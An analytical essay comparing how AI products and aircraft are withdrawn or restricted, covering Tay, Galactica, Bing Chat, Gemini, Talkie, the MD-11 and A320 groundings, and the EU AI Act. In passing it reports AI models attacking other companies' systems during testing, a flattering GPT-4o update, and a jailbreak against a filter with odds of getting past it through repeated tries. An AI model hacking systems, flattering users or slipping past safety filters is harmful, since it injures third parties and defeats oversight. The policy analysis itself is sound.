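None of these figures is the chance that a company will withdraw a faulty AI product, because the databases cover incidents, and one product can have many. They also miss faults that nobody reported. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that the AI Incident Database depends on news coverage, which is almost all in English and favours surprising or controversial events. A product that a company fixes or withdraws before anyone notices is unlikely to appear, so the true share of faults that lead to a withdrawal could be higher than 4 to 6 percent. It could also be lower, if most faulty products attract no attention and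 stay online.

The databases are even less useful for measuring speed. Their editors have tried since 2023 to record official company responses, but Richards and colleagues found only five that were official and proactive in a database of 962 incidents. Companies rarely publish when they first learned of a fault, and outsiders can't work out how long they waited without that date.

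## Who decided, and who could have overruled them?

Microsoft, Meta and Google decided for themselves when to withdraw or limit Tay, Galactica, Bing Chat and Gemini's images of people. They acted under public criticism, and there is no record of a regulator's order in any of the four cases. Aviation also depends partly on voluntary action. In November 2025 two cargo airlines stopped flying the MD-11 a day before the FAA required it. Distributors can also act, as Apple did a year later when it removed the chatbot app Talkie from its store. By December 2026 the European Commission could have an AI model taken off the EU market, but no US agency had a power written specifically for that purpose.

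### The maker as judge

In each of the four cases, the company that built the product also judged how serious the fault was, chose the remedy and decided how long it should last. None had published a threshold for acting in advance, such as a rate of false or offensive answers. In aviation, separate organisations do these jobs. Boeing designs an aircraft, airlines fly it, and the FAA can overrule both.

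A few outsiders could have intervened. Twitter could have suspended Tay's account, and Hugging Face could have removed Galactica's files from its website. Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to stop ChatGPT in Italy six weeks after Microsoft capped Bing Chat. European regulators might have found similar grounds against Bing. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, reached a 2021 settlement that required the photo app maker Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos.

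But those laws deal with privacy and deception, and many of the faults in the four cases involved neither. An inaccurate picture of a nineteenth-century senator probably breaks no law in most countries. For faults of that kind, nobody outside the company could have forced it to withdraw the product or stopped it from bringing the product back too early.

### Fast, or only when embarrassed?

Self-interest can make a company act quickly. The company also knows its system better than a regulator does and can already turn it off. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, without having to prove that it was unsafe or prepare for an appeal. The FAA had the legal power to ground the 737 MAX, but left it flying for months after its own staff forecast more crashes.

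Microsoft and Meta mainly risked their reputations, which a fault damages only once people hear about it. Both had early signs of trouble, Microsoft from a user's complaint about Bing and Meta from Galactica's test results, but each acted only once examples were circulating widely, and then within days.

The remedies also matched how much each company needed the product. Microsoft withdrew Tay completely and Meta did the same with the Galactica demo, but both were experiments. Microsoft needed Bing Chat to compete with Google and only restricted it, and Google kept Gemini running without one function. A more innocent explanation is that these two products had more limited faults, since Bing seemed to fail mainly in long conversations and Gemini's worst faults were in its pictures. Four cases are too few to show which explanation matters more.

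Embarrassment does not always lead to action either. Meta kept its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online despite similar bad press. Publicity probably made the companies act quickly once a fault was widely known, but gave them little reason to act on faults that only they or a few users had noticed. Testing this properly would require a list of products that companies withdrew quietly on their own evidence, and companies seldom announce such decisions.

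### The MD-11 grounding

On 4 November 2025, UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11 freighter, lost its left engine and the pylon attaching it to the wing while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed 15 people. UPS kept flying MD-11s at first, and two days later one flew from Louisville to Honolulu, the lost aircraft's route, according to FreightWaves' *UPS and FedEx halt MD-11 flying to conduct safety review*.

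Boeing, which had taken over the MD-11's maker in 1997, said on the evening of 7 November that it had recommended that the three airlines operating the freighter suspend flights while engineers did more analysis. UPS and FedEx did so immediately. UPS said it had acted "proactively at the recommendation of the aircraft manufacturer", DW reported. Boeing could not compel the airlines to stop, and at that point they could have resumed flights whenever they liked.

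The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive the next day. Nobody yet knew why the engine had come off, so the agency could not prescribe a repair. It prohibited every MD-11 from flying until the operator had inspected and corrected the aircraft using a method the agency approved. The directive affected 109 US-registered aircraft. Many of them were presumably in storage, since FreightWaves put the number of MD-11 freighters in service at about 70.

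Most of the active fleet had already stopped flying, so the directive had little effect on flights that day. It bound Western Global, the smallest of the three operators, regardless of what that airline had decided. It also meant that UPS and FedEx could no longer resume flying on their own judgment.

The grounding lasted about six months. On 24 April 2026, McGarvey (2026), a congressman from Kentucky, urged the FAA to make it permanent. He counted at least ten MD-11s lost in accidents since 1990 and noted that the agency can revoke a type certificate, the approval that every aircraft of a given design depends on. In May the FAA instead approved Boeing's procedure for returning the aircraft to service (Transport Topics, *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review*). The work included a new bearing in the engine mount on each side of the aircraft (OPB, *NTSB hearing will probe cause of fiery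 UPS jet crash*, 2026).

FedEx resumed flying its MD-11s on the weekend of 9 May, but UPS had already retired its own. The FAA's approval set a minimum standard, and each airline could be stricter.

The aircraft returned to service before the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had finished investigating the accident. On 20 May, its final report and its finding on the probable cause were still to come (NTSB, 2026). FedEx had most of its 29 MD-11s back in service by 30 September and plans to retire them by 2032, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026). In late November one of them overran a runway in Miami, a different kind of accident from the loss of an engine. The NTSB is investigating.

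### The warnings before the MD-11 crash

In 2011, Boeing told MD-11 operators that the part later found cracked in the UPS aircraft had failed on three others. The NTSB has since found ten more failures of the bearing in the engine's rear mount, according to Aviation Week. Operators reported seven of these to Boeing and four to the FAA. They reported only two to both, and did not report the most recent, on a FedEx aircraft in December 2022, to either.

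These reports led to a single formal safety case covering two of the failures. The 2007 rules allowed this, but the same reports would lead to several cases today, which could prompt the FAA to look for a pattern. After the accident, UPS inspected its 26 remaining MD-11s and found fractured bearing rings on three.

UPS had never required the detailed inspections needed to spot the problem (Bangor Daily News, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*, 2026). The airline says it was following Boeing's guidance (Betz, *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections*, 2026).

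The MD-11 case is only limited evidence that a regulator with legal power will act before a disaster. The FAA could have ordered inspections at any time, but it had heard about fewer than half of the failures.

### Apple removes Talkie

MiniMax, a company in Shanghai, owns Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters, often romantically. Talkie had about 11 million monthly users across its app and website in October 2026. In November, Australia's ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, collected accounts from parents whose children had received sexual and abusive messages from Talkie's characters. Apple removed the app from its store worldwide after the reporters asked it for comment, citing sexual content, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026).

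Sources disagree on when Apple removed Talkie. AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026) gives Wednesday 25 November, the day the investigation appeared. Faisal's *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (2026) cites tracking data showing that Talkie disappeared from all 51 national stores that carried it on 17 and 18 November. The earlier account is more specific, and other outlets may have mistaken the publication date for the removal date.

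MiniMax had much more to lose than Apple. Talkie and its Chinese version brought in over 60 percent of the company's income in 2024, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally Over Alleged Inappropriate Messages* (2026). Some of what critics objected to was deliberate. Faisal reports that MiniMax's internal documents described an aim to "continuously deepen emotional bonds" with users, and that engineers were told to penalise chatbots that could not keep a conversation going in testing. A company is unlikely to withdraw a product that works as intended, so a distributor may be the only one willing to act in such a case.

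Copies of Talkie already installed on iPhones kept working after Apple's decision, and the app stayed available on the web, according to Faisal, the only source on this point. On 24 November it was also still on Google Play, where users had downloaded it more than 50 million times. Apple's decision was like halting deliveries of a new aircraft while leaving the existing fleet flying. Only MiniMax could have stopped every copy at once, assuming the characters run on its servers.

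Removing an app from a store can make it harder to fix. When Google removes an app from its store, people who have installed it can keep using it but cannot update it, so they would not receive a stronger age check if the maker released one.

Talkie had also returned after an earlier removal from Apple's US store, in 2024. Chen's *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store* attributes that removal to unspecified "technical reasons", while Prokerala attributes it to objectionable material created by users. MiniMax launched a new version in 2025, but neither it nor Apple is known to have explained what had changed. Apple has published rules on sexual content, whereas Microsoft, Meta and Google had no published rules for their own decisions. However, a developer who disputes a removal must appeal to Apple's own review board.

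### What the law allowed in December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest power to stop a model. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Although this is a request, since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

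The threshold for using this power is vague. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about large-scale harm in the EU. The clause on withdrawal and recall doesn't include that condition, so a request only has to meet the article's general requirement that it be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may talk to the provider first and accept binding commitments instead. A provider can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

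The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover cases like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked other companies' systems during testing. Article 93 also applies to models, but the fault in Gemini's pictures probably lay in the product built around the model.

US state laws rely mainly on disclosure and penalties:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.
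- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.
- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

California's and New York's AI laws do not give officials the power to order a model offline, and Illinois's appears not to either. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Under the enacted laws, state officials will get reports about dangerous models but will need another law or a court to stop one. With the MD-11, the FAA had the power to act but received too few reports.

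No federal statute deals specifically with withdrawing a model, which is why the Commerce Department turned to export law in June 2026. Transformer, an AI policy publication, described three major proposals before Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

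- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

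Schiff's bill comes closest to aircraft type certification. A regulator that has approved a model knows what the developer promised and can compare that with what happens later.

### Should governments have a standing power to withdraw models?

One argument for such a power is that publicity does not expose every danger. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model are usually not the developer's customers and may never learn which model the attackers used, so the developer's concern for its reputation gives them little protection. Another is that a company may depend too heavily on a product to withdraw it voluntarily, as MiniMax may have depended on Talkie.

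A power written into law can also restrain the officials who use it. A statute could specify what evidence an official needs, who reviews the order and what the company must show to end it. Those rules would answer the main criticism of the June order against Anthropic. Companies may also take a warning more seriously when an order could follow. UPS and FedEx knew that the FAA could ground the MD-11, and this may have made Boeing's recommendation easier to accept.

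Opponents of letting officials withdraw AI models have good reason to fear political misuse. Conservatives accused Gemini of bias, and an official who could withdraw a model on that ground could use the threat to influence its answers about politics. The administration that stopped Anthropic's models was already in a dispute with the company. A power limited to serious physical harm or cyberattacks would be harder to abuse than one that applies wherever action is "necessary and appropriate".

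Another objection is that regulators cannot yet measure well how dangerous a model is. The FAA can compare an aircraft with its certified design and draw on decades of accident data. Anthropic and the government could not agree on how serious a single jailbreak was. Officials who must decide quickly on such evidence will sometimes stop a model that is safe enough, and its users will be harmed, as security teams were in June when they lost a tool for finding software flaws.

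Developers might also report fewer incidents if a report could lead to a product's withdrawal. Reporting on the MD-11 was patchy even though aviation is a mature industry, but there is no sign that fear of a grounding was the reason. Mandatory reporting deadlines like those in California and New York would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

The case for a standing power is strongest for severe dangers that the public cannot see. It is weak for faults like Tay's and Gemini's, where the main harm was offence and the companies acted within days of the outcry. Such a power would also need faster review than aviation law provides, because an order may end before a judge can rule on it, as the one against Anthropic did.

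## How does switching off an AI product differ from grounding aircraft?

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change or stop it for every user at once, whereas aircraft belong to hundreds of airlines that must each stop or repair their own. Even so, the difference in speed can be a matter of days. In November 2025, airlines dealt with faulty software on nearly all of about 6,000 Airbus jets in three days, while OpenAI had needed one day to roll back GPT-4o. The standards of proof for returning to service differ more. Aviation authorities publish what must change before an aircraft flies again, but AI companies have mostly decided for themselves when a product was ready to return.

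### The A320 software rollback

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down without any command from its pilots. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and landed in Tampa. Eighteen passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, which drew on the NTSB's preliminary report.

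Airbus suspected the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which moves the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025), its notice to airlines, explains that one model of this computer was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104, because intense radiation could corrupt the data it used. In the worst case, the elevators could move on their own and put more load on the aircraft than its structure can bear. Earlier versions did not have this weakness, so airlines could go back to L103+.

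Airbus sent the alert on Friday 28 November, and the same day the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA required airlines to make the repair before an affected aircraft's next flight. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which later replaced the emergency order and kept its main terms, permits up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where technicians can do the work. About 3,000 of the 11,300 A320-family jets in service were in the air when Airbus acted, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News.

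The order was narrower than a grounding. Aircraft without the faulty combination of computer and software kept flying, as the airline news service ch-aviation pointed out. The FAA's order covered 2,007 US aircraft, but only about 550 needed work, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

There were two kinds of repair:

- If the aircraft and its computers could accept new software, technicians uploaded L103+ to the two computers one at a time and checked the part number after each upload.
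- Otherwise they removed both computers and installed replacements that already had L103+.

Airbus allowed three hours of labour per aircraft, which the FAA priced at $255. Industry sources first told Reuters that more than 1,000 jets might need new hardware, but later lowered that figure. On 1 December Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 aircraft still needed the work.

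Besides taking time, the rollback to L103+ may have removed a newer protective feature from some aircraft, since Airbus' alert lists L104 as supporting a package called "Safety Beyond Standard". OpenAI faced a similar trade-off with GPT-4o, because restoring the earlier version also undid any improvements from the April update.

### Reaching every copy

Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic shut down both models at 12:25 a.m. Eastern time on 13 June, about seven hours after it received the Commerce Department's letter. No customer had to do anything. By contrast, repairing 6,000 jets at three hours each would take up to 18,000 hours of labour, spread across airlines on several continents.

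A developer that hosts its own model also knows which version each user gets. Airbus did not have complete, current records of which software its customers' jets were running, according to industry sources in a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld. The alert gave no serial numbers, and airlines spent about 24 hours working out which jets needed the repair. One Finnair flight waited on the tarmac while staff checked. At least one major airline also had too few data loaders, the devices technicians carry into the cockpit and connect by cable to upload software.

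That cable is a deliberate precaution against cyberattacks. If Airbus could change the flight controls of every A320 remotely, it could have fixed the fault much faster, but an intruder could also have introduced one. Central control of an AI model carries the same risk, and it spreads accidental mistakes just as quickly. OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT too flattering reached users through the same system that later removed it. By contrast, airlines that install new software gradually may discover a fault while part of the fleet still has the old version.

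### Five ways to correct a released model

Switching a model off is only one of the options available to its developer. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, group the possible responses to a dangerous model already in use into five kinds:

- **User-based restrictions** block particular people or admit only approved ones. The Commerce Department's list of organisations that could use Mythos 5 from 26 June was a restriction of this kind.
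- **Access frequency limits** cap how much people can use a model in a given time, like Bing Chat's daily limit.
- **Capability or feature restrictions** narrow what the model can do. They include filtering its answers and resetting a session after a set number of prompts, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat. Google's pause of Gemini's images of people also fits here.
- **Use case restrictions** forbid high-stakes applications or stop a model from using certain tools, such as a web browser.
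- **Shutdown** ranges from taking a model off the market to destroying it.

Developers can combine these measures to suit the danger. The paper's shutdown category also includes a moratorium that lasts until an independent review approves the model's return. This is the measure closest to a grounding, and none of the companies that withdrew or limited their products from Tay onwards voluntarily adopted one. O'Brien and colleagues don't give rollbacks their own category. They treat them mainly as a fallback for customers, and note that a developer may have to withdraw older versions too if it cannot tell whether they share the fault.

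O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to decide in advance what will trigger each corrective measure and who can order it. Microsoft's experience with its Bing chatbot offers some support. According to their paper, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, credited preparation with reducing red tape when the company had to repair the chatbot.

Such planning was voluntary in 2023, but by 2026 the law had begun to require some of it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI's August rules on when staff should pause a training run resemble the written triggers the paper recommended.

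O'Brien and colleagues were writing about models the public could already use, but OpenAI's most serious incidents in 2026 happened during internal testing, where banning users or removing a product would not have helped. OpenAI instead tightened permissions, network access and the isolation of its test environments, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Some of the paper's measures can still work before release, such as limiting a model's tools, which OpenAI did when it resumed training without internet access in October.

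### Blocking an ability without removing it

An aircraft's functions often depend on each other. Airlines could not simply have flown the 737 MAX with MCAS disabled, because the aircraft needed MCAS to meet US handling rules. Google, by contrast, could stop Gemini from generating images of people without affecting how it answered questions.

A capability can be removed more cleanly from a product than from a model, though. Google could stop Gemini from passing on requests for pictures of people, but the image model behind it could still draw them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 work the same way. Nachez explains in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic applies the safeguards as a separate layer while the model is running, rather than building them into its weights. Fable 5 therefore contains the hacking skills that Anthropic offers to Mythos 5's users, but behind filters. O'Brien and colleagues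 point out that even further training may only steer a model away from dangerous answers without erasing its ability to give them.

Replacing L104 removed the faulty software from the aircraft, whereas a filter leaves the dangerous capability in the AI model and blocks attempts to use it. Anthropic's new filter blocked more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique that Amazon had found. If it blocked exactly 99 percent and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 69 times would have an even chance of getting through at least once, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. Real attempts may not be independent, and Anthropic could ban someone who kept trying. A filter therefore works better with limits on users.

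### Copies that stay in use

A developer can withdraw only the copies of a model that it controls. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights from their framework because restrictions on them would be "largely unenforceable". When Meta closed the Galactica website, the closure did not affect the copies people had already downloaded. A developer also cannot switch off a stolen model on someone else's computers.

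Aircraft are also outside the manufacturer's control, but they are large, registered and few. An authority knows who owns each one and can bar it from the country's airspace. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make more copies in secret.

Large-scale use is harder to hide. Serving a big model to many people takes a lot of computing power, which most operators rent from cloud companies. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that cloud companies check the identity of their largest customers and help trace and shut down dangerous models. These measures might stop a popular service built on a withdrawn model, but probably not one person using a small model at home.

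A model can also keep running inside other companies' products. If those products send requests to the developer's servers, the developer can cut them all off at once. If a partner runs its own copy, the developer needs the partner's cooperation, so O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require it. They also recommend that developers record who has access to a model and where it runs.

In aviation, part numbers help identify which aircraft share a fault. EASA's directive lists two part numbers for computers with the L104 software and applies to 41 versions of the A319, A320 and A321. By contrast, Google's explanation of the Gemini failure left outsiders guessing whether its other products had similar tuning.

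### Flight data and screenshots

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX after 346 deaths, when flight data linked the two crashes. The evidence against the A320 software was much weaker, consisting of an engineering assessment and one incident with minor injuries. Sources told Reuters that the link between the two was possible but unproven, and EASA's directive describes the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor".

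Regulators could reasonably act on less evidence because the repair was quick and cheap. A simple rule is to stop a product when

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the fault will cause an accident, H is the harm the accident would do and C is the cost of stopping. If an accident would cost $1 billion and a stop costs $1 million, for example, stopping is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1 percent. For the A320, C was a few hours' work per aircraft and a weekend of disrupted flights. For the 737 MAX it was months without the aircraft, because Boeing had no repair ready. That may help to explain why the FAA hesitated in December 2018, but it does not justify the delay, since the agency's own forecast put H at more than 2,900 deaths over the fleet's lifetime.

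By this rule, AI companies did not need evidence as thorough as a crash investigation's to switch off an experiment or an image function. Their evidence was screenshots and complaints. A screenshot can show that a fault exists but not how often it occurs, and it may leave out the earlier messages that led to the fault. But AI faults are much easier to reproduce than crashes. Reporters could type their own requests into Gemini and see within minutes whether the complaints were true.

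The companies also had their own records. Google could probably have sampled Gemini's images and estimated how often they were wrong, but it published no estimate. OpenAI did take offline a tool for detecting AI-written text because of its low accuracy, according to O'Brien and colleagues.

The harms also differ. A fatal crash is irreversible and undisputedly a disaster, whereas people disagreed about how much harm Gemini's pictures did, and readers could check Galactica's references before relying on them. More recent harms from AI have been graver and have fallen on people who never chose to use the product, such as the women and children in Grok's sexualised images or the companies that OpenAI's models hacked. Such victims cannot protect themselves by ignoring a bad answer, so the case for stopping the system early is stronger.

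### Could anyone have failed the test?

To determine whether an A320 could carry passengers again, a technician only had to check that the computer's part number was no longer L104. This was enough because regulators had already certified the earlier software. Nearly all the aircraft had been flying again for months by the public consultation on the permanent directive in April 2026.

The 737 MAX needed new software, so the FAA had to test whether the repair worked. In AI cases, it is useful to ask whether the company could have failed a test set by someone else. Such a test requires an outside examiner, a standard known in advance and someone with the power to refuse the product's return.

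| Case | Published conditions for return | Outside technical test | Who could refuse return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | yes | yes, by the FAA and others | aviation authorities |
| Airbus A320 family | yes | not needed for software already certified | aviation authorities |
| Bing Chat, longer sessions | no | none announced | Microsoft |
| ChatGPT in Italy | yes | none announced | the Garante |
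| Gemini's images of people | no | none announced | Google |
| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia | unknown | none announced | the two governments |
| Fable 5 | no | yes, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | the Commerce Department |

Italy's conditions came closest to a test that a company could visibly fail. Anyone could have noticed if OpenAI had not posted an objection form by the deadline. But none of the conditions measured how accurate ChatGPT's answers were.

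Outside testers examined Fable 5, unlike ChatGPT in Italy, but no pass mark was published. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the new safeguards as US-approved. The government could have withheld its approval, but the public does not know what result would have made it do so. No outside examiner in any of the AI cases measured the fault against a standard published beforehand.

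Such a standard would have been possible for Gemini. An outside tester could have written 300 requests for historical scenes, kept them secret so that Google could not tune the system to them, and required every picture to be free of obvious errors. If Gemini got one request in 100 wrong, it would have about a 5 percent chance of passing, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A pass would therefore be good evidence that the error rate was below 1 percent, at least for requests like those in the test.

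A service with many users may need a stricter limit on errors. ChatGPT had at least 71 million users on an average day in April 2025, so an error rate of 1 percent would mean 710,000 faulty answers a day even if each user asked only one question. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million requests without a failure. Checking a part number cannot establish whether a language model is fit for use, so somebody has to choose an acceptable error rate. Google and Microsoft did not disclose the rates they chose.

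O'Brien and colleagues argue for an "extremely high bar" before a developer re-releases a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, with auditors and other outsiders ideally helping to test it. If no repair is good enough, they think the developer should retire the model. This standard is sensible for a model that can carry out cyberattacks, but it would be excessive for one that produces inaccurate pictures.

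### Does it matter that early chatbots were experiments?

One objection to the comparison is that few people needed the early chatbots. Nobody's work stopped when Tay went offline, but grounding an aircraft strands passengers and can threaten an airline. The A320 recall affected more than 70 percent of Avianca's fleet, and the Colombian airline stopped selling tickets for travel until 8 December. On this view, how quickly Microsoft and Meta withdrew their experiments is weak evidence of what a company would do with a product people rely on.

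O'Brien and colleagues anticipated the problem. They noted that Tay and Galactica had gone offline too soon for other businesses to build much on them, and worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more customers depended on them. They gave several reasons why a company may hesitate:

- A withdrawal can break customers' own products, which damages the developer's reputation.
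- The developer loses income, and customers may move to a rival and stay there.
- Its contracts may not allow it to cut off the service.
- Less cautious competitors may keep similar models on sale, so the developer bears the cost while the danger remains.

The paper suggests refunds, backup systems and contracts that expressly permit a withdrawal. Developers could also share the losses through a mutual insurance fund, as shipowners do. These measures would help with the first three problems, but only an agreement between companies or a law that binds them all would deal with the last.

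Dependence on AI products has grown since then. ChatGPT had become a mass product by 2025, and in 2026 Legion LegalTech's software for lawyers relied on Fable 5. A shutdown now causes disruption more like that of a grounding, so the objection applies to Tay and Galactica but is much weaker for the cases since 2025.

The record since 2025 partly supports the worry that dependence on an AI product makes it hard to switch off. OpenAI corrected GPT-4o within days even though hundreds of millions of people used it, so dependence did not prevent action, but the company chose a remedy that kept ChatGPT running. xAI likewise kept Grok's private chatbot online while it suspended the public replies. No company in these cases chose to take a widely used AI product entirely offline. Anthropic reportedly resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5, but it also thought the weakness was trivial, and the model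 was only three days old, so users had had little time to come to depend on it.

An aircraft that has landed is safe, so regulators can let flights finish and then forbid the next one. Stopping an AI model may itself be dangerous if an emergency service or power company is using it at the time, and this risk grows as more organisations depend on AI. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that such customers arrange a fallback in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its customers could still use Opus 4.8. If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, they would have had to find another supplier or do without.
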